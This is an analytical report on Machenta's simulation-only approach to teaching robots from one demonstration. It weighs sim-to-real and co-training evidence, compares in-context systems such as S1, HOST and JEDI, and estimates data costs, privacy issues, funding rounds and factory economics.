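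The scores also include partial credit. A robot that passed every mug from one hand to the other but never hung one up would score 50%. Partial credit matters less for the best SimScale policies, which scored above 96%. A failed attempt at putting the charger in the drawer loses at least 0.3 points, so a score of 96% means at least 87% of attempts succeeded completely.

*MolmoB0T* provides the best evidence that a simulation-trained policy can work in places nobody copied into the simulator. In 120 pick-and-place attempts across four real settings, its main policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. Part of the gap comes from the network's design, since a version that used the architecture of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded only 46.5% of the time. That version still did much better than π0 itself,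 so the simulated data also helped.

Pick-and-place is a favourable test for simulation, since the objects are mostly rigid and small errors rarely matter. When the MolmoB0T researchers tried a policy on real doors, it grasped the handle in 4 of 9 attempts and opened the door in 2. Hardware faults interfered with that test, so the result is weak evidence of the policy's true success rate.

Other simulation-only results are weaker. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of 35% on a real Franka arm after training on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. This was higher than the average for a different kind of policy trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations, but it is still too low to be much use in a factory.

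### Evidence for adding real data

Mixing the two kinds of data, which roboticists call co-training, is simple. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the training error as

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{real}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of drawing each training example from the simulated data. At $\alpha = 0.9$, one example in ten is real, even if the developer has 10,000 simulated demonstrations and only 50 real ones. Each real demonstration then appears many times during training and can correct errors that all the simulated ones share.

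Three studies from 2025 show how much the benefit can vary. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* tested an arm and a humanoid on six tasks, including pouring and closing a door. *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* had a robot hand move five different objects between its fingers. In *Real2Render2Real*, a robot put a mug on a coffee maker after training on 150 real demonstrations, 1,000 rendered ones or both. The last row of the table is for π0-FAST, one of the policies in that study.

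| Study | Simulated only | Real only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* | | 45.3% | 83.2% |
| *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation* | 32.0% | 54.0% | 71.3% |
| *Real2Render2Real* | 80.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The robot hand results are the strongest evidence for using real data. Turning an object between two fingers depends on exactly when it slips, which simulators model poorly, and training on simulated data alone worked much worse than training on real data alone. But adding 10,000 simulated trajectories to the real ones raised success by 17 percentage points. In a test with one object, adding more real demonstrations stopped helping after about 200. For that object, training on both kinds of data together succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for training in simulation first and then on real data.

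Part of the gain in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* comes from one task, closing the door, where the success rate rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average still rises substantially, from about 52% to 80%. But these figures compare mixed data with real data alone, so they show the value of adding simulation to real demonstrations, not what a company like Machenta loses by leaving the real ones out.

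The mug results probably come from 15 attempts each, since all the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth. The difference between 80.0% and 73.3% would then be one attempt. A diffusion policy in the same study gained far more from mixing, rising from 40.0% to 86.7%. π0-FAST was already a large pretrained model, which may be why it had less to gain.

Training on a mix of simulated and real data doesn't work for every policy. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), researchers raised the ratio of simulated to real demonstrations from 1:1 to 5:1. A diffusion policy's success rate rose from 60% to 80% on one difficult task and from 30% to 50% on another. ACT, an older kind of policy, failed every time on both tasks with every mixture. The researchers attributed this to its difficulty with contact-rich manipulation.

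These results suggest that a simulation-only model is realistic for packing and tidying rigid objects, the examples Machenta gives. The case is much weaker for jobs that depend on friction or force, though a small amount of real data from many tasks might be enough for those. Machenta could collect that data once and still ask users only for a demonstration, but it could no longer claim to use no real data. Instant Policy's extra training on a handful of real demonstrations was a similar step.

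### Reports from companies

Sunrise Robotics, a Slovenian company, has put simulation-trained robots in factories. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Factory robots trained in virtual worlds win $40m backing* (2026), the company says its robot cells have been working at customers' sites for 18 months and one installation can handle over 1,000 parts a day. Each cell has two arms and several cameras, and the first ones mainly move circuit boards for testing and cutting.

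Sunrise uses video of the customer's workstation and of a person doing the job to build a virtual copy of the workstation, then trains the robot there before delivery. Asteelflash, an electronics manufacturer in England, said its cell was running within hours of arriving, a few months after Sunrise first collected data. The customer avoids a long interruption on the factory floor but still waits months for the robot, far longer than Machenta's users are supposed to wait.

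Eighteen months of factory work is stronger evidence of durability than any of the laboratory tests, which usually involve 10 or 20 attempts per task. But Sunrise gives no failure rate. At 1,000 parts a day, a robot that succeeded 99% of the time would still fail ten times daily. Sunrise's cells can retry, move to a safe position or call a worker, and their value depends heavily on how often they call one. The company also continues to use real data after training, by turning factory errors into tests for later versions of its software.

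Antioch, a New York startup, sells simulation mainly for testing. According to The Next Web's *Antioch raises $32m to test robots in simulation before they touch hardware*, the company models a customer's machine, sensors and software, then calibrates the model against real recordings. It programs the known parts, such as the machine's geometry, and trains a network on data to learn the rest. Customers can run thousands of scenarios at once and look for failures before trying a change on hardware.

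Amazon's Ring, one of Antioch's customers, says the simulations closely matched its physical tests, including scenarios that weren't used for calibration. Including those scenarios is the right way to check a simulator, because it can match the recordings used to calibrate it and still be wrong about other scenarios. However, Ring mostly makes doorbells and security cameras, and accurate simulations of a camera are weak evidence that a simulator can predict whether a gripper will drop a mug.

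Yang and colleagues tested two policies for handling bananas, both in simulation and on a real robot. The policy trained on real data succeeded on 40% of real attempts and 31% of simulated ones, while the policy trained on simulated data succeeded on 35% and 39%. The simulated results gave a fair idea of how hard the task was but ranked the two policies in the opposite order. Each policy had only 20 real attempts, and their real results differed by one success.

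## Other robots that learn from a single example

S1, HOST and JEDI, three systems from the second half of 2026, also do new tasks from as little as one example, and all three train partly on real-world data. A September 2026 survey of in-context learning for robots by Huang and colleagues covers 412 publications, nearly half of which first appeared in 2026.

### Examples, training data and weights

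The survey sorts systems mainly by how they turn an example into movement. Instant Policy feeds the demonstration to a network that outputs actions directly, while MT3 transfers a recorded movement to the new scene. Some other systems predict what the robot's cameras should see next and derive the movements from that, and others turn the example into a program that separate software runs. Huang and colleagues treat the kind of example, the training data and any change to the weights as separate choices that can be combined in many ways.

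The example can be a recording of the robot's own arm, a video of a person, or text. The text can be an instruction or a written record of movements, which systems such as RoboPrompt and Keypoint Action Tokens give to a language model as examples.

Sources of robot training data differ in how easy they are to use and how much they record. Teleoperation records the commands a robot received, but it is slow and ties up a robot. People can work faster with a hand-held gripper that tracks its own motion. Video of people at work is the most plentiful source, but it contains no robot commands. Simulation records everything, including contacts, but only as the simulator models it.

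Learning from one example can also involve changing the network's weights. Huang and colleagues describe an early method that used a single demonstration to retrain the network, and two recent ones, RoboTTT and WAM-TTT, that adjust part of it during the task or just before. Deleting the example puts a robot with fixed weights back exactly as it was, but if the weights have changed, somebody has to restore the old ones.

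### S1: ten-minute tasks from one video

Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, from August 2026, describes a model whose prompt is one video of a person doing the task. The room, camera angle and hands in the video can differ from the robot's own. In training, S1 learned to predict a robot's actions with a demonstration as the only description of the task. Its weights don't change when a user shows it a new task.

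Skild AI demonstrated four tasks that it says were absent from the training data: potting a plant, cooking a pancake, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. The tasks take up to ten minutes and involve dozens of steps, far more than the short tasks in the Instant Policy experiments. The company published a timeline for the plant task. Staff started recording at 9:16 p.m. and had a finished video by 9:22, and the robot began work at 9:27. Those 11 minutes don't include the 22 minutes staff spent setting up the scene.

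To measure S1's performance, Skild AI trained two versions of the model on the same data, one that takes a video and one that takes an instruction in words. With 100,000 hours of data, the video version succeeded on 66% of steps in unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for the language version. With only 1,000 hours, the language version did better on familiar tasks, by 53% to 43%. Skild AI suggests that a model with little data can overfit to the details of the videos. If so, a company that wants to use demonstrations as prompts needs a very large training set.

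The 66% is easy to misread, because it counts steps, not whole tasks. When the robot failed a step, a person stepped in so that it could attempt the next one. If the steps were independent, the chance of finishing a five-step task without help would be

$$0.66^5 \approx 0.13$$

or about one in eight. For 20 steps, it would be about one in 4,000. The true rates are probably better than this, because failures tend to cluster in the hardest steps. But Skild AI gives no success rate for whole tasks and no number of attempts, so its videos show that S1 can complete a ten-minute task, not how often it does.

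Skild AI also estimated that the language version needed about 380 teleoperated demonstrations of a new task to match the 66% that S1 reached from one video. With 2,000 demonstrations, the language version reached 86%, so a factory that will run one job for years might prefer to collect them. Huang and colleagues describe a similar crossover in tests of Keypoint Action Tokens, where prompting did well with few examples and training a policy did better with many.

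S1 could handle moved and substituted objects. In one informal example, the video showed a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water and used that to water the plant. S1's performance fell considerably when, in a new layout, the robot had to make half of the movements with its other arm and so could no longer closely follow the plan shown in the video.

The claim that the tasks were new depends on the company's own checks. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, told Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, that staff searched all their "millions of hours" of data for flipping and found none. That is a good check, though the data may still contain similar wrist turns under another name. Pathak also said that S1 isn't quite ready for homes and that Skild hasn't yet had time to scale it to humanoids.

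S1's training data include teleoperation, recordings from wearable or hand-held devices, human video and simulation. Skild AI calls betting on a single source "short-sighted" and rates simulation as cheap to scale but low in diversity. This criticism directly challenges Machenta's approach, and the plateau in Instant Policy's results gives it some support. Pathak seems less sure, because Wessling's summary of the interview describes simulation as very diverse.

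### HOST: matching the robot's progress to a video

*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives far more detail about a system that also works from one human video. The researchers work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, the company X Square Robot and Tsinghua University. Their robot has two arms and three cameras, and receives a written instruction as well as the video.

People and robots work at different speeds, which makes it hard to train a network to follow a video. Suppose a person moves a cup in 2 seconds and the robot takes 6. Three seconds into its movement, the robot is halfway through, so it should be following the video at the 1-second mark. Before the main training, Chen and colleagues trained a separate network to match the frames of two recordings by how far the task has progressed. They used these matches to decide what HOST should predict:

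$$t_i = m_{v\to r}\left(m_{r\to v}(t) + i\right), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, H-1$$

$m_{r\to v}(t)$ is the video frame that matches the robot's current moment $t$, and $m_{v\to r}$ converts a video frame back into a moment in the robot's recording. $H$ is the number of video frames to follow. In the cup example, the next half-second of video corresponds to the robot's next 1.5 seconds, so the network must predict what the robot sees and does during those 1.5 seconds. An ordinary system would predict a fixed stretch of the robot's recording, regardless of what the person does in the video.

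While the robot runs, HOST repeatedly estimates how far the robot has got in the video, generates images of what the robot's cameras should see next, and works out 32 small movements that would lead to those images. The robot carries out all 32 before it looks again.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of matching by progress on unfamiliar tasks.

| Part of the video supplied | What the network predicts | Success |
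|---|---|---|
| All of it | A fixed stretch of the robot's recording | 21% |
| A section chosen by clock time | A fixed stretch | 29% |
| A section chosen by progress | A fixed stretch | 45% |
| A section chosen by progress | The stretch that matches the video | 62% |

The first and last versions differ by 41 points, so a robot can have the right video and still use it poorly. The intermediate predictions also matter. A version that kept the matching but went straight from video to movements succeeded 34% of the time.

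HOST's training data are almost the opposite of Machenta's. Chen and colleagues began with 193,462 robot trajectories from 229 tasks, using one recording of a task as the example and another as the correct answer. They then added 5,847 human videos, each paired with robot recordings of the same task. HOST performed poorly without the first stage. The pairs are similar to a set of pseudo-demonstrations, except that all the trajectories come from real tasks.

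The researchers tested HOST on 50 new tasks, with 20 attempts at each and the objects in random positions. It had some success on every task. Its 62% average appears to cover only the tasks on which they also ran other systems. On those tasks, the best rival that used the same human video reached about 19%, and the best that used only an instruction reached about 17%.

Chen and colleagues also trained the instruction-based systems on 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each new task. The best system reached 56% after at least four hours of recording and training per task. HOST needed 29 seconds on average, essentially the time it takes to record the video. This figure isn't directly comparable to Skild's 11 minutes, because Skild's tasks are longer and its figure includes the wait before the robot starts.

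The extra training also damaged old skills. On seven tasks the robots could already do, the retrained systems kept only 20% to 43% of their earlier performance, while HOST lost almost none because its weights hadn't changed. Developers can often reduce this damage by mixing old demonstrations into the new training, so the comparison may exaggerate the harm from retraining. HOST can also save each video and retrieve it when a similar task comes up.

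HOST's performance fell by 1 percentage point with different lighting, 4 with different objects, 6 in a different scene, and 9 when a person moved an object during the task. Chen and colleagues tested only one kind of robot, and they point out that a video doesn't show how hard the person in it pressed. They also expect retrieval to become less reliable as the collection grows and includes tasks that look almost alike.

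### JEDI: fitting many demonstrations into the prompt

A single demonstration can take thousands of tokens, the units in which a network processes its input, so most in-context systems accept only one or two. *JEDI* (Liang, He and colleagues, October 2026) compresses each demonstration into eight short lists of numbers, which the robot can store and reuse, and can take 16 demonstrations at once.

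The difficulty is deciding what to keep. A compressor that learns only to help predict the next action may keep the goal and lose the method, such as which object to pick up first. JEDI's compressor also has to help predict what the robot will see at the next key moment, for example when the gripper closes. Even that isn't enough, because the current image alone often gives the answer away. Liang and colleagues therefore swap in a wrong demonstration during training and penalise the network unless its prediction gets clearly worse:

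$$L = \max\left(0,\ 0.1 + e_{\text{right}} - e_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

Here $e_{\text{right}}$ and $e_{\text{wrong}}$ are the prediction errors with the right and wrong demonstrations. If the errors are 0.30 and 0.32, the demonstration barely affects the network's prediction, and the penalty is 0.08. If they are 0.30 and 0.45, there is no penalty. Some wrong demonstrations show another task, and others show the same task done differently.

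Liang and colleagues gave the robot no instruction and demonstrated a goal other than the usual one in the same simulated scene. With this training, JEDI achieved the demonstrated goal in 74.9% of rollouts, compared with 34.1% for the same network trained only to predict actions. In another test, JEDI put away two objects in the demonstrated order 84.1% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the other network. These experiments are close to the check that Huang and colleagues recommend, in which only the demonstration changes.

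Liang and colleagues also ran their own implementation of Instant Policy on the same unseen simulated tasks. These came from RLBench and three parts of LIBERO, another standard set of tasks.

| Tasks | Instant Policy, 1 demonstration | JEDI, 1 demonstration | JEDI, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 83.1% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 69.1% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 47.1% | 63.0% | 69.1% |
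| RLBench | 77.1% | 82.1% | 86.3% |

This is the closest to a direct comparison between Instant Policy and a newer rival, and JEDI leads throughout. But JEDI started from π0, a large robot model already trained on real-world data, so its lead may come partly from that training. Liang and colleagues also had to add language input to Instant Policy. Both systems trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, which is much easier preparation than training only on random pseudo-tasks.

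A user with many recorded demonstrations also has to choose which ones to supply. JEDI's prediction network can rank them by how well each one predicts what happens in the others. When the demonstrations had varied layouts, choosing eight this way gave 74% success, compared with 55% for choosing at random.

For the real-world tests, Liang and colleagues trained JEDI further on 160 recordings from ten tasks, half showing robots and half showing human hands. They tried it on five new manipulation tasks, including stacking cups and placing a paper roll on a holder, with five attempts at each. Given one human-hand video, it succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts, the same as the version trained only to predict actions. It succeeded in 21 attempts with eight such videos and in 23 with eight recordings of the robot.

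Some of the success in these tests came from the instruction. In a separate comparison on two of the tasks, JEDI succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with eight videos and 10 of 20 with the videos hidden. So when a robot also receives an instruction, a good result on a new task is weak evidence that it learned from the example.

JEDI has narrower aims than S1 or HOST. Liang and colleagues claim only that it can handle new objects, arrangements and goals made up of movements it has already practised. The real-world tasks allowed errors of about a centimetre, and the containers were at least twice as big as the objects. Wiping and pouring may be difficult, because they often lack the pauses and gripper movements that the software uses to find key moments.

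### Reimagine Robotics: show, watch and correct

Reimagine Robotics, a company based in London and Sydney, has designed its product so that a factory robot doesn't have to succeed at its first attempt. According to The Robot Report's *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), workers show the robot a task, watch it try, and correct it on the spot. The company's chief executive, Jonathan Scholz, previously led Google DeepMind's applied robotics team.

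The company's robots already work for customers. At a plastics business, they look after 3D printers overnight, removing print beds, operating latches and pressing controls. The customer's own staff then used the system to automate washing, curing and drying. In another project, three robots take apart used hard drives to recover valuable materials. Reimagine says it cut the time to prototype and test a new behaviour for this project from about a day to about 10 minutes.

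A correction can supply what one demonstration leaves out. If a robot grasps a latch too low, a worker can fix that mistake, whereas a user of Instant Policy would probably have to record another demonstration and hope it made the difference clear. But somebody has to stay and watch the robot. Reimagine's 10 minutes covers a first prototype and test, which may be far from a robot that can run unattended all night. The Robot Report gives no success rates and doesn't explain what data the company trains on or whether corrections change the weights.

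### Why the success rates don't form a ranking

The table sets these systems beside Instant Policy and what Machenta has said about its own model.

| System | Example | Source of training data | Extra training per task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Policy | Usually two recordings of the robot's arm | Simulation, plus a few real demonstrations for the real robot | None | 89% of real attempts |
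| S1 | One human video | Teleoperation, capture devices, human video and simulation | None | 66% of steps, with people fixing failures |
| HOST | One human video and an instruction | Real robot recordings and human videos | None | 62% of real attempts |
| JEDI | 1 to 16 robot recordings or human-hand videos, usually with an instruction | Simulated tasks and real recordings, starting from π0 | None | 60% of real attempts with one hand video, 84% with eight |
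| Reimagine Robotics | A worker's demonstration and corrections | Not public | Not public | About 10 minutes to prototype and test a behaviour |
| Machenta | One demonstration, format unclear | Simulation only, according to the company | None, according to the company | No success rate |

Instant Policy's 89%, the highest number, doesn't show that it is the best of these systems, because they were tested differently. Instant Policy's users guided the robot's arm twice, and the objects in the main test had already appeared in those demonstrations. HOST had to work from a video of a person's hands and do tasks whose movements were missing from its training data. S1's percentage measures something different from the others.

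The choice of tasks alone can change a system's score substantially. Liang and colleagues' version of Instant Policy succeeded on 47% to 83% of attempts, depending on the set of simulated tasks. That 36-point range is larger than most of the gaps between the systems in the table.

A fair test would have an independent group choose the tasks and keep them secret until the developers had finalised their models. Every system would control the same kind of arm, gripper and cameras. Developers could adapt their systems to this equipment beforehand on separate practice tasks. For each test task, one person would record a video of themselves doing the job by hand, then guide the robot through it from the same starting position, so that each system could have a demonstration in the format it needs. The group would also record how long each demonstration took.

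A wider test should copy the controls Liang and colleagues used in their real-robot tests. They put the objects in the same marked positions for every method, randomised the order of the methods, fixed the scoring rules in advance, and had a person judge the videos without knowing which method had produced them. An attempt would count as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without help, and the number of steps completed could be a second score.

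Each system would need a good number of attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, using the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm, the number for each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For rates of 60% and 70%, this gives about 350 attempts per system. Ten attempts at each of 35 tasks would be better than 50 at each of seven, because buyers care about tasks that nobody has tried yet. At two minutes an attempt, each system would need about 12 hours of robot time. Ten-minute tasks like Skild's would take nearly 60 hours.

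Some further attempts should use the wrong demonstration or none at all, to measure how much of each score comes from the example. The test would still compare finished products rather than training methods. To find out whether simulated data are better than real data, researchers would have to train the same network on each, as Yang and colleagues did for a humanoid.

Outsiders could run such a test only if Skild AI and Machenta both agreed to take part. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* reports that S1 has no downloadable weights or public interface, and Machenta has no product on sale.

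## What the money pays for and when fast teaching saves money

Because Machenta plans to train its robots on simulated data, it can spend its $40 million on computing and on researchers who improve the generator. If it trained on recordings of real work, it would also have to pay people for every hour they recorded.

### What simulated data costs

The computing can be very cheap. Instant Policy trained for about 120 hours on one gaming graphics card, which would cost $60 to rent at an assumed 50 cents an hour. Machenta's model is presumably much larger, but $10 million would rent a more powerful data-centre chip for about 3.3 million hours at an assumed $3 an hour.

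Researchers may well cost more than that. If Machenta grew from 11 staff to 30, paying all 30 an assumed $250,000 a year each would cost $22.5 million over three years. Hiring researchers might also be the better use of the money, because Instant Policy's results levelled off with more of the same data and someone has to work out what else the generator should vary. Machenta hasn't published a budget, so all these figures are illustrative.

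### Paying people to record their work

Koetsier (2026) reports in *Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars* that Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, has committed a billion dollars to a programme called Index. The plan is to collect 16 million videos from around the world. If all the money went on videos, each would cost about $60, but the money may also have to cover computing and staff.

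Microagi, a startup in Munich, has a data-collection arm called Shift that pays more than 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves doing physical work. The Next Web's *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* reports that Shift sells this footage to companies building robot models. Microagi also records workers in its customers' factories, using cameras and sensor gloves, and uses the recordings to adapt existing models to one job. Maxinsights collects footage of 5,000 contractors doing chores (Dina, 2026, *Maxinsights*).

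The recordings show real light, real materials and how skilled people handle them, all of which a simulator can only approximate. Video alone lacks the forces and robot commands, though gloves may supply some of this data, depending on their sensors.

A lot of real footage is also unusable. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microagi nabs $55M to teach factory robots how to work* (2026), robot developers need good lighting and a full view of the arms and hands, which is one reason they can't simply use YouTube.

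Neither Microagi nor Maxinsights publishes an hourly price, but wages allow a rough estimate. Skild AI's comparison of demonstrations and written instructions used up to 100,000 hours of data. Filming that much at an assumed wage of $20 an hour would cost $2 million, not counting equipment, checking and rejected footage. Machenta could afford that, so cost alone doesn't explain why it uses only simulation.

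Cost matters much more if robots need far more data than this. The Next Web reports that roboticist Ken Goldberg puts the gap between robot data and the text that trained language models at 100,000 years. If he means continuous recording, that is 876 million hours, or about $17.5 billion in wages at the same rate. Shift's 20,000 people would need 44 years to film that much if each recorded 1,000 hours a year. A simulator could produce it much sooner, but the data would help only if it were varied and realistic enough.

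Some investors and founders see value in both simulated and real-world data. Harry Mellsop, a co-founder of the simulation company Antioch, told Koetsier that real-world data is the gold standard and that simulation lets companies manage with less of it. Union Square Ventures co-led Machenta's round and also led one for Tutor Intelligence, whose robots learn from people while working in the field.

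### Privacy

Shift offered New Yorkers free home cleaning in return for letting the cleaners wear cameras. The footage could show family photographs, medicines, letters or a child walking through the room. The person who booked the cleaning has presumably agreed to the filming, but a flatmate or visitor may not have. The cleaner's consent is also complicated if refusing the camera means losing the work.

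Selling the footage makes it harder to withdraw consent. Several buyers may have copies of a video, and even if a company deletes its copy, removing the video's influence from a model already trained on it is difficult. Neither The Next Web nor SiliconANGLE reports how long Shift keeps its recordings, whether it blurs faces, or what happens if somebody withdraws consent. In a factory, the recordings could also reveal trade secrets or let managers monitor how fast each person works.

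People may also be helping to automate their own jobs. Bercan Kilic, Microagi's chief executive, answers that Europe and the United States are running out of workers. That may be true for factories as a whole, but it doesn't help a cleaner who loses their job.

Simulated training data avoids most of these problems, as Carrillo suggests. Machenta's customers would still have cameras running while they demonstrated tasks and while the robot worked. They would need to know whether those images stayed on site, which the launch reports don't cover.

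### Machenta's round compared with others

Company announcements often combine different kinds of funding in one headline figure. A seed round usually pays for research and a first product, and the next round, Series A, usually pays for expansion once the company has some customers. Equity investors get a share of the company, whereas the company has to repay debt.

| Company | Round | Amount | Business |
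|---|---|---|---|
| Walden Robotics | Seed | $300 million | Factory robots that learn from demonstrations |
| Enigma | Seed | $70 million | Research on how people interact with robots |
| Microagi | Seed | $55 million | Recordings of work, and adapting models to factories |
| Machenta | Seed | $40 million | A model that learns from one demonstration |
| Maxinsights | Seed | $30 million | Footage of chores |
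| Humanoid | Series A | $152 million | Wheeled robots |
| Sunrise Robotics | Series A, equity and debt | $40 million | Factory robot cells |
| Antioch | Series A | $32 million | Simulation software |

The figure for Walden comes from NextView, one of its investors, which puts the company's valuation at $1.1 billion. Enigma's figure comes from Popa (2026), in *Enigma raised $70M to let anyone online control its robots*, while SiliconANGLE's *Enigma raises $71M to develop foundation models for robots* (2026) gives a figure $1 million higher. Enigma has spent some of its money on hardware and has more than 100 robots in hangars in Israel and California.

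Sunrise raised the same headline amount as Machenta, but MoveTheNeedle.news reports that the company wouldn't say how much of it was debt. Sunrise and Antioch had each raised $8.5 million in seed funding. Machenta raised nearly five times as much as either did at the seed stage, and about as much as each raised once it had customers.

The other British rounds found are consistent with Imperial's claim of a UK record for robotics seed funding. Tech.eu's *Matta raises $14M to develop “sentient factory” technology* (2025) covers a London company that makes AI for factories, and The Next Web's *Stanhope AI raises $8M to build adaptive AI for robotics and defence* covers another London seed round. The Oxford Magazine's *Oxford spinout Stateful Robotics secures $4.8m to advance real-world robot intelligence* covers money the company raised before its seed round. IT Brief UK reports that Reimagine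 Robotics has also had only pre-seed funding.

London's Humanoid raised far more, but in a Series A rather than a seed round (Stanciuc, 2026, *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*). These few rounds support Imperial's claim but don't prove it, because they aren't a full list of British seed funding.

Machenta's $40 million raise is a record only in Britain. Microagi and Enigma both raised more, and Walden raised over seven times as much. Dina notes that other rivals are valued at more than $10 billion. Machenta can't outspend them on data collection, so it needs simulated data good enough that it doesn't have to.

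### How much time one demonstration saves

A factory that makes the same part for years can spread the cost of programming a robot over millions of parts, so fast teaching saves it little. Fast teaching matters more in high-mix, low-volume production, where a factory makes many products in small batches. MoveTheNeedle.news gives the example of an electronics plant whose next order may need a circuit board of a different size, a new test fixture or another sequence of steps. If each change requires an outside engineer, the robot may cost more than it saves.

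Suppose such a factory teaches its robot 40 new tasks a year. Assume that each demonstration takes two minutes, one to record and one to put the objects back. With $n$ demonstrations per task, the hours of work per year are

$$H = \frac{40 \times n \times 2}{60}$$

| Demonstrations per task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| 200 | 267 |
| 20 | 27 |
| 1 | 1.3 |

Going from 200 demonstrations to one saves about 265 hours, or $10,600 at an assumed labour cost of $40 an hour. The saving falls to about 25 hours if a pretrained rival needs only 20 demonstrations. It also shrinks if most orders are repeats, because either kind of robot can reuse what it learned last time.

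Two minutes may be too short to demonstrate a delicate job. In *'Not Folding Towels at Holiday Inn'*, Konrad (2026) describes trying to teleoperate a robot arm at the startup Nidus to grip a wire about three inches from its end, then line the end up with a rotating wheel. A longer demonstration would increase the saving in proportion, but a single example is also less likely to be enough for a delicate task.

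The delay probably matters more than the labour. With about 250 working days a year and 40 tasks, the factory has roughly six days for each. Recording 200 demonstrations takes nearly seven hours, and Johns says that training ordinarily takes another couple of days. The robot would therefore spend about half the time available for the batch without making anything. The factory could prepare earlier, but only if it had the new parts and a free robot in advance. With one demonstration and no training, the robot could start the same morning. Koetsier says that Machenta's approach, if it works as promised, would allow retasking in minutes instead of weeks.

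### How failures can cancel the saving

A factory also has to count the time workers spend dealing with failures after the robot starts. Suppose the robot performs 1,000 operations a day, and each failure takes a worker two minutes.

| Success rate | Failures a day | Worker's time a year |
|---|---|---|
| 79.1% | 209 | 1,742 hours |
| 95% | 50 | 417 hours |
| 99% | 10 | 83 hours |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8 hours |

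At 95%, dealing with failures takes 409 hours a year more than at 99.9%. If the robot taught from one demonstration succeeds 95% of the time and the one taught from 200 succeeds 99.9% of the time, the faster teaching loses the factory about 140 hours a year. The two come out even when the difference in failure rates is

$$\frac{265 \times 60}{1{,}000 \times 250 \times 2} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 percentage points. Any larger difference cancels the entire saving in teaching time.

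The calculation shows that small differences in reliability matter, not that 200 demonstrations would get a robot to 99.9%. Many policies trained on that much data do far worse. The first row of the table uses the success rate that Qian and colleagues measured for SynthICL with one demonstration. At that rate, a worker would spend seven hours a day fixing mistakes, so the factory might as well have the worker do the job. Without success rates for Machenta's model, a buyer can't tell which row applies to it.

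Some failures also cause bigger losses than two minutes of work. If one in ten of the extra failures at 95% broke a $20 part, the damage would come to about $24,500 a year, more than twice the value of the labour saved. A jam could stop the machines further down the line. But a dropped cardboard box may waste only the time it takes to pick it up, so packing boxes is a sensible job to start with.

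The robot can fix some failures itself. If it notices every failure and can try once more, with the same 95% chance of success, the share of operations that still fail is

$$0.05^2 = 0.0025$$

and the number a day falls from 50 to about 2.5. In practice the gain will be smaller, because whatever spoiled the first attempt, such as a part lying at an odd angle, often spoils the next one too. The robot also has to notice that it has failed.

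Nomagic, a warehouse-robot company, has focused on situations where its robots get stuck and call for help. The company says it roughly halved the rate of the most common ones by using a vision-language-action model (Fortune, 2026). This is less ambitious than using a learned model to teach a robot entire jobs, but it directly reduces the cost of failures, and customers already pay for it.

Testing can also use up the time that fast teaching saves. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a factory would need to see about 3,000 operations in a row without a failure, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. At 1,000 operations a day, that takes three days, half the length of the batch in this example. A robot that only just meets that standard would usually fail the test. Most factories would probably start production with somebody watching the robot, so the comparison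 should also include the cost of that person.

### What the factory still has to pay for

One demonstration shows the robot how to move, but the gripper still has to fit the part. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that a new product may require a new gripper or fixture (a frame that holds the part in place) even in Sunrise's standard robot cells. If just six of the 40 new tasks each needed a $2,000 fixture, the factory would spend $12,000, more than the value of the teaching time it saved.

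Safety checks also depend on the task. An arm that is safe around people while it carries cardboard may not be safe once it carries a blade. Sunrise's cells have radar that slows or stops the arms when someone comes too close, but that can't replace a check of what the robot is holding and where it might drop the load. Teaching a robot in two minutes could make these checks harder, because workers could introduce new tasks faster than anyone could review them.

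Then the robot has to work with everything around it. Something has to bring it parts, signal when a machine has finished, and take the results away. Microagi adapts models that other companies have already trained, yet it still sends its own engineers to each customer's site, SiliconANGLE reports. Output can also rise without teaching the robot anything new. In one case study described by MoveTheNeedle.news, changing only the motion settings of Sunrise's arms raised output from 72 to 90 parts an hour, or 144 more parts over an eight-hour shift.

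Fast teaching therefore saves the most money where tasks change often, one gripper can handle most of the products, and mistakes cost little and are easy to notice. Packing mixed orders could meet all three conditions. Assembling electronics meets the first condition but often not the other two.

### Machenta's customers and revenue

Machenta doesn't appear to have disclosed any customers, paid pilots, prices or revenue. The launch reports mention none, and searches found none elsewhere. Rob's account of Creandum's visit describes a demonstration for an investor, not a trial at a customer's site.

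Several of the other companies report more commercial progress, although much of it is not revenue. Nidus says it reached "seven figures" in bookings within four months, according to Konrad, but bookings can include orders not yet delivered. Stanciuc reports that Humanoid claims 34,000 pre-orders, which buyers can often cancel. Antioch has named Ring and the manufacturing company Launchpad as customers, The Next Web reports. Microagi has five companies collecting data and one preparing to put robots on a production line.

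A company about a year old with 11 staff could easily have no customers yet, and Machenta's seed money is meant to pay for research. But its main selling point is the time a factory would save, which can't be measured in a lab where researchers choose the tasks and reset the objects. A paid pilot could show how often workers need to teach the robot a new task, how many demonstrations they give, and how many times a day they have to help it.
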